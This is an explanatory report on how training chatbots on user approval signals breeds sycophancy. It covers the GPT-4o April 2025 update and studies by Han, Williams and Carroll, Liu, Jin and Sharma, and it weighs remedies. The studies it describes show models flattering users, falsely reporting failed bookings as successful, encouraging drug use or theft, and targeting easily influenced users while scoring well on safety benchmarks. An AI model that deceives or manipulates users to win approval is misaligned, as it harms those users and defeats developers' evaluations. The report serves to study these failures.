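Hearts are so rare that these percentages come from small counts of roughly 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 for the three versions. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the interval treats every prompt as independent although one person can send many. The 28% gain is much more certain.

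The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions at both weights. At the higher weight, it sometimes said goodbye in every message to a user who had not finished the conversation. This happened because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The probability of a heart is the probability that the user likes the message times the probability that a user who likes it will click, and a farewell can raise the second without raising the first. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

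The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, because people rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data hardly reduced this bias, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract it. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

New clicks could correct a habit like saying goodbye mid-conversation, because users have little reason to send a heart in response, but not behaviour that users reward, such as flattery.

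### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On 28 April, it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

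OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals it uses to shape its models. In the second, it said the update had added a reward based on those ratings, alongside changes to the chatbot's memory and the freshness of its data.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that changes which had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Neither account includes a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs, so we can't tell from the episode how much of the flattery came from clicks.

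There is stronger evidence that the tests failed, since OpenAI was describing its own decisions. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the few users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", and no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

The advance test measured, among other things, the share of thumbs-up. If users click thumbs-up more often for flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training and in a test that counts clicks. To detect the problem, a developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on the same users' immediate reactions.

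OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. It also planned to run a trial phase for volunteers and give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. It did not say whether it would keep the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer repeatedly collects users' clicks and trains a chatbot on them, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, they treated the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO and had the updated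 chatbot talk to the simulated users again.

In one scenario, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened or talk the user out of the trip. In the other scenarios it learned to agree with extreme political views, play down the risks of a harmful choice and encourage people who wanted to take drugs or steal. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

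At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy scenario so that only some users were easily influenced, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when 2% were easily influenced, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised them by background information in the prompt, which usually hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but targeting also emerged without such hints.

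A calculation shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose most users approve 90% of cautious answers and 10% of encouraging ones, while the easily influenced 2% approve 20% of cautious answers and 90% of encouraging ones.

| Behaviour | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Cautious with everyone | 88.6% |
| Encouraging with everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouraging only with the easily influenced 2% | 90.0% |

Training favours the third behaviour because it does not reduce approval among the majority. A developer who watches the overall approval rate would see it rise by only 1.4 points.

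Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard, one of which was to mix general safety data into each round of training. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were a poor guide to harmful behaviour, since the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no differently than before training.

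The other safeguard was a second language model that removed conversations with harmful answers before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the chatbot from inventing successful bookings. The chatbot instead learned to steer people away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. In the therapy and politics scenarios, the filter removed much of the harmful behaviour, but the chatbot learned to be harmful from the borderline cases that remained.

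Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful, so the effect isn't limited to one small chatbot. The main uncertainty is how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. Williams and colleagues call their scenario about risky choices unrealistic. The experiments show that a chatbot can learn to find and exploit easily influenced users if they exist, but not how many people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs.

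### Approval in the next message

A user who never clicks may still reveal an opinion of a response in the next message. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort user messages from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, and 31% tried an earlier request again, usually with a hint about what had been missing. Only 1.25% expressed praise.

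eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a study with the opposite balance. By mid-2025, positive follow-up messages were more than four times as frequent as negative ones. The two studies cover different conversations, but they also differ in what they count. A message such as "Could you add the dates?" is a new attempt in the first study, but it doesn't sound negative. People find these judgments hard too. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, human annotators in the second study reached an agreement of only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

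The developer therefore has to choose a reference point on the user's behalf. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) asks a language model whether the user's latest message is positive or negative, and tells it to lean towards negative if the message sounds neutral. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) scores the message from −1 to 1, based on emotional keywords and changes of topic, and compares the score with the same user's running average. If a cheerful user averages 0.5, a message that scores 0.3 counts against the chatbot. This comparison corrects for differences in how warmly people write, which a plain thumbs-up can't do.

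A poorly chosen signal can teach bad behaviour. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), a chatbot that favoured messages likely to get any reply produced controversial messages most often, possibly because such messages provoke people into answering. A signal that combined joy in the conversation with length halved the share of controversial messages, from 17% to 8.5%.

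*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether users' praise and complaints make good training data. The language model used as a classifier agreed with human annotators about 55% of the time when sorting every follow-up message into praise, complaint or neither. Some of the praise was also misleading, because users thanked a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused.

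They used KTO to train two 7-billion-parameter models on answers that users had praised or complained about. For comparison, they had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to randomly chosen prompts and trained the small models to imitate those answers. The table shows results for data from WildChat. MT-Bench consists of 80 short conversations, while WildBench uses longer and harder requests from real users.

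| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |

The inferred labels helped Mistral, the weaker model, but did little or nothing for Vicuna. Imitating a stronger model worked better in every column, but it requires access to such a model.

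The wording of a complaint gives more information than the fact that it is negative, but using it also produced mixed results. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers to address the complaints, Vicuna's score on MT-Bench rose to 6.86, but its score on WildBench fell to 23.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

Jin and colleagues had more success with a similar idea. Their model rewrote its answer after a complaint and then learned to prefer the new version. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the users were simulated, and their complaints came from a dataset in which people had marked the wrong steps in mathematical solutions. Every complaint therefore pointed to a step that an annotator had judged wrong, which real users' complaints won't always do.

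### Evidence for remedies

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction assumes that people judge an answer more accurately after living with its consequences. The best evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who examined over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model flagged conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over personal decisions. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

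When a conversation contained signs that users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, for example by sending a message it had written, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. Many of these users expressed regret. When there were signs that users had come to believe something false, the share was still above average, presumably because they hadn't noticed. Asking people later could therefore help with advice they come to regret, but not with errors they never discover. This evidence is indirect, since nobody asked the same person twice and each thumb applied to a whole conversation.

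Delaying ratings can also fail if a harmful choice has pleasant consequences at first. In Williams and colleagues' scenario about risky choices, users gave their later ratings after acting on the chatbot's advice. The harmful choice felt good in the short term, so the chatbot learned to recommend it.

Another remedy is to combine clicks with judgments from trained annotators. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues reported a test of a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgment, and had the model pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. The answers it picked were about as likely to take over the user's judgment as answers picked at random. Such a model would neither add to the bias in the clicks nor remove it. Williams and colleagues' failure with safety data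 also suggests that general-purpose labels don't reliably cancel a specific incentive.

Limiting the weight of clicks has the most direct support, because Han and colleagues varied that weight and kept the other rewards the same. At a weight of 0.1, the chatbot lost a quarter as much helpfulness as at 0.3, and they saw no repeated farewells. It still asked only half as many follow-up questions as before, so a small weight reduces the side effects but doesn't eliminate them. Han and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.
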